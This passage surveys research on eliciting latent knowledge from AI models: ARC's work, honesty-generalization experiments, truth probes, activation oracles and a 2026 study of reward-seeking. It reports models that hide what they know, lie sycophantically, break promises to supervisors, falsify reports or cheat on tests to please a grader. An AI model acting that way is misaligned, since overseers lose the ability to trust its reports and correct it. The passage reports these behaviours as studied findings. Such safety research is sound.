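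The Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to submit proposals. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a proposal that survived the known counterexamples, so that the breaker would need a new one, even if the proposal didn't solve the problem. In the first round, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to 8 of them (*ELK First Round Contest Winners*). By the end, it had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honorable mentions, for a total of $274,000. Some entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

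In November 2022, Christiano described a different approach, developed with Xu, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. One would first find out why the predictor forecasts a video of a safe diamond in ordinary cases, then check whether the same reason explains the forecast for each new plan. Normally the video shows a diamond because there is a diamond in front of the camera. If someone has put up a picture of one instead, the forecast looks the same but has a different explanation, so the system warns the owner. No one has to translate the predictor's concepts into words for this to work.

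To build this, ARC needed a precise account of what it means to explain a network's behavior, and developing one became its main line of work. Detecting anomalies also proved hard in practice. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston and colleagues (2025) found that some detectors did well on particular tasks but none worked across all models and tasks. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher describes the idea as "mostly on the back burner" and adds that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

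ARC's work in 2026 centers on using a network's weights to estimate what it will do. The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results, which can miss a catastrophic behavior that occurs once in a billion cases. ARC instead calculates how the distribution of inputs changes from layer to layer. It conjectures that, for any network architecture, some method of this kind does at least as well on average as random sampling, and calls this the "matching sampling principle". ARC has such a method for one simple type of network with random weights. Trained networks are harder because training builds structure into the weights, and ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of such structure.

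Christiano, who had left to head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, returned in 2026 as ARC's executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, he explains that understanding why a model's answers are good in training should let researchers predict when they will go bad, for instance because the model gives true answers only when it classifies its input as coming from training. The plan assumes that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and he gives that less than even odds. His doubt is close to the breaker's 2021 argument against AI assistants, except that ARC now hopes gradient descent can search for the explanations too. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete.

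## How to test whether a model reports what it knows

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (July 2021), Christiano proposed a way to test optimism about generalization. Experimenters choose questions they know the answers to, leave those questions out of training, and see how the model answers them.

### The French experiment

Christiano's example is a language model like GPT-3 that has learned to predict English and French text without a large collection of translations. It predicts French sentences well, so it must understand a good deal of French. Trainers then fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) to answer questions in English about French sentences. The training questions cover grammar and definitions, which the trainers can look up in a textbook or dictionary. The trainers pretend they can't judge tone, so they never train on questions like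 "does the speaker seem angry or sad?" After training, bilingual judges score the model's answers about tone.

Christiano drew this as a grid, an idea he took from a talk by the researcher John Schulman:

| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives plausible answers | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives accurate answers | Trained | Trained | Tested |

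The top row is meant to rule out the possibility that the model lacks the relevant information. A model that uses tone to predict the next word has some information about tone, so if it answers questions about tone badly, the failure is in the reporting. Some categories are also harder than others, so Christiano suggested comparing two models on the same category, one trained on it and one not.

Christiano guessed that training on grammar and definitions alone wouldn't be enough, which is why the grid has a middle row. Someone who knows no French can see that "*en colère* means 'angry'" doesn't answer a question about whether the author is angry or sad, so trainers can penalize such replies without knowing the right answer. They can also check whether a claim about tone fits the literal meaning of the sentence, or whether the model describes the same phrase consistently in different contexts.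 A model that passes all these checks either answers truthfully or has learned to make up convincing answers. He found it fairly plausible that answering truthfully about tone would be easiest to learn, since the model already has to answer truthfully about grammar and definitions.

Christiano wanted three to five categories of questions because he thought the real problem had about that many, even though machine-learning systems usually generalize better from a thousand categories than from three. People answer questions in one category quickly and in another with careful thought. In a third, even careful people make mistakes that a very thorough analysis would catch, and in a fourth, they never get the right answer. To answer the last category honestly, a model has to generalize from only two or three earlier increases in difficulty.

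Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%. His biggest concern was that the test might be too easy. The text a language model learns from includes honest answers to questions about French, but hardly any convincing nonsense about French. The model could do well by imitating people who know the language, but imitation wouldn't help with questions nobody has answered. A better test would use a program that learns to explain its own StarCraft games without having read anything about StarCraft.

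Christiano didn't expect systems like GPT-3 to follow the instrumental policy, so a good result would not have resolved his main worry. Optimists would have found a bad result harder to explain away, because the test uses only questions the model knows enough to answer. He was skeptical of anyone who would accept a bad result and still expect future models to be honest just because they were smarter.

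### What correct feedback leaves open

The French experiment depends on judges who know more than the trainers pretend to know. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* contains two theorems about training without such judges. In its example, an engineer labels code samples as correct or incorrect, and a model learns to predict correctness. The theorems concern "robustly capable" models, which get the best possible expected score however the situation changes.

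If the engineer makes predictable mistakes in the training labels, such as always missing one kind of bug, every robustly capable model will repeat them, because pointing out the bug would lower its score. This is the extreme case of Christiano's argument about labeling errors. The result follows almost directly from the definition of capability, and a real model that scores less than perfectly could still be honest.

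Suppose every training label is right, but the engineer would miss subtle bugs in other code. A model that predicts correctness and a model that predicts the engineer's verdict both get perfect training scores. If the training strategy could produce any robustly capable model, it may produce the one that predicts the engineer's verdict.

Optimists can accept this theorem and still expect the inductive bias of training to favor honesty. The theorem does not give a probability that they are wrong. It also assumes that the model and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so it does not address ontology mismatch.

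### A weak supervisor for a strong model

To see whether a model copies its supervisor's mistakes, experimenters can use a supervisor who is known to be worse than they are. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI with a small model in the supervisor's role:

1. Fine-tune a small model on true labels, then have it label new examples, mistakes included.
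2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels, to see how well it can do.

Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − supervisor) / (best possible − supervisor)

For example, if the supervisor's accuracy were 60%, the student's 75% and the best possible 90%, the student would recover 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the best possible, or half. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also score 60%, so it would recover none of them.

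On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. Burns and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. This raised the figure to nearly 80%. But students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

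The students did copy some mistakes, agreeing with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the supervisor was much weaker, a student often improved and then got worse during its first pass through the training data. Larger students copied fewer of the mistakes, which is encouraging. But Burns and colleagues expected that, with unlimited data, plain training on the weak labels would end in perfect imitation, as the first impossibility theorem implies.

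This is close to the half of the June post about labeling errors, but it differs from the naive training strategy, which uses only questions that humans answer reliably. It is probably also too easy, because a large language model has a detailed model of people that it could reuse to predict their answers, and it may have nothing similar for the mistakes of a small network. Burns and colleagues raised this problem themselves, along with Christiano's worry about pretraining text.

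### Reading knowledge from a model's internals

Experimenters can also ignore the model's answers and look at its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that they fit to examples labeled true or false. The probe is a very small version of the reporter in the ELK report.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tests probes on models trained to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name is Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with Bob's name accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, such as 21 + 34 = 65. The team made 96 such models from 8 base models and 12 datasets.

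In the hardest test, they fitted probes to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. Because Alice is always right, a probe for "this is true" and a probe for "the model will call this true" fit her examples equally well, and they give different answers only on Bob's questions. The June post described the same ambiguity in the model rather than in a probe.

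The scores are AUROC values, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one (0.5 is guessing). The best method scored 0.79. A probe that had learned Bob's errors scored 0.53 and one trained on true labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87, so the method recovered about 75% of the difference. It recovered 89% when it didn't have to generalize from easy to hard questions. Probes on the middle layers worked best, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to say.

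Mallen and colleagues showed that a model can keep usable knowledge of the truth while it gives false answers. They didn't test whether a model trained on checkable questions will report that knowledge. They also produced the models' errors with a brief fine-tuning that mostly adjusted a small set of added weights. When they trained all the weights instead, the best method's recovery on the hard test fell from 76% to 69%.

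In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five kinds of truth, but a probe trained on sycophantic lying (telling users what they want to hear) did not transfer to those five. A probe trained on every kind did well on all of them, so a common signal exists, but finding it took labels of every kind. Transfer involving sycophancy was much better in models that had not yet had chat training, so a single truth signal may be harder to find in a finished assistant.

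*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) tests harder questions more directly. Probes transferred well among simple factual tasks but poorly to harder ones, however the prompt was worded. Even probes trained directly on one of the harder tasks, which involved lists of cities, reached only about 0.8. This may be because the model doesn't know some of the answers, an explanation Christiano designed his grid to rule out.

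**Activation oracles.** In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. This is much closer to the reporter Christiano had in mind than a probe, which gives a single number. In one test, the model under study had to get a user to guess the word "tree" without saying it, as in the game Taboo. The oracle named both the goal and the word from the activations alone. Oracles with narrow training often handled very different tasks, and more varied training data improved them further.

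This supports optimism about generalization, since the oracle learns from questions with known answers and then handles new kinds. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies a serious problem with such tests. An oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. If the Taboo conversation mentions leaves and bark, any reader could guess the word. Such an oracle resembles the human simulator, because it ignores how the other model interpreted the text. A convincing test needs facts that the model knows but that can't be inferred from the text.

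### Coherence in place of human answers

Christiano hoped that consistency checks would help where people can't judge accuracy. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) relied on consistency alone, without human answers. Its algorithm searches for a set of true/false labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another. In the version for large datasets, the model first labels everything and the algorithm removes contradictions. It then splits the data into parts, trains the model on all parts but one, relabels the part left out, and repeats.

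Fine-tuning on the resulting labels can match fine-tuning on true labels, at least for small training sets. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers the explanation that such methods succeed when the pretrained model's expectations already closely approximate the process that generated the data. That condition plausibly holds for subjects people have written about at length. But if everyone gets a question wrong, the most coherent labels might repeat the mistake. The method therefore resembles the middle row of Christiano's grid, without the accurate answers that were supposed to pull the model toward the truth.

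Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested both approaches under less favorable conditions. For the easy-to-hard approach, they fitted a probe to simple number comparisons and applied it to harder tasks, such as identifying which of two solutions to a math word problem is correct. They also tested coherence-based methods that use no labels.

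They then added a misleading cue to the math problems by saying in the prompt that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. They also asked which statements in a political set were factually correct, but almost every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Combining the two approaches sometimes helped, but no method was reliable.

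When the same number-comparison probe was used to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones, it scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion weights and 0.67 on one with 8 billion. Larger models may therefore generalize better on some tasks, though a single comparison is weak evidence.

Of the 2026 experiments, this one comes closest to the June question because it moves from easy labeled questions to hard ones and includes a cue about what someone believes. The drop in accuracy is the kind of failure Christiano feared. But Canavan and colleagues used prompts and probes instead of fine-tuning the models to answer, as the naive strategy would. A sentence in the prompt about a character's opinion is also a much cruder signal than a model's own prediction of what its trainers will believe.

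### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model pursues a high score or what its developers intend. It does this by changing the model's beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores outputs in training. The paper defines reward-seeking as the extent to which the model's behavior depends on those beliefs.

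Telling the model in its prompt what the grader rewards sometimes works as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account on OpenAI's blog, describes a version of o3 that was asked for a random odd number but returned 4 after noticing a stray note about a grader that rewards even ones. But models can also recognize such a note as a test and choose whatever they think the testers want to see. The team therefore instilled beliefs about the grader by training the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents.

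The experiment used two copies of each model. The first copy's documents describe a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another, and the second copy's documents swap these preferences. Both copies then write code. If the first copy uses the style its grader rewards 90% of the time and the second copy uses that same style 20% of the time (made-up figures), the gap is 70 points in the grader's favor. The documents have to give the grader and the users different preferences because, if they described only the grader, a model might assume that users want the same thing.

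The team applied this to four checkpoints, versions saved at different stages of one o3 training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader in conflicts with users, with OpenAI's leadership and with a fictional EU law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on some others.

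A further test was about honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then can't finish its task without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other set reversed this. The models broke their promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
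|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models that they already knew had learned to please a particular party. It mostly identified that party correctly, although a model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four tests. They also tried the method on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points for one, up from 33 for the original model, and 15 points for the other, up from 2.

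This is the strongest evidence so far that ordinary training can produce something like the instrumental policy. It also fits Christiano's 2021 guess that simple forms of that policy would appear well before deceptive alignment. However, the method can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal. The evidence for the trend comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and training on the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways.

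The study also does not test the June question. Choosing a code style or keeping a promise is different from reporting a fact that nobody else can see, and these checkpoints learned from automated graders rather than from human answers to checkable questions. The late checkpoint was honest 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. We still don't know what such a model would report about an intruder its grader could never detect.
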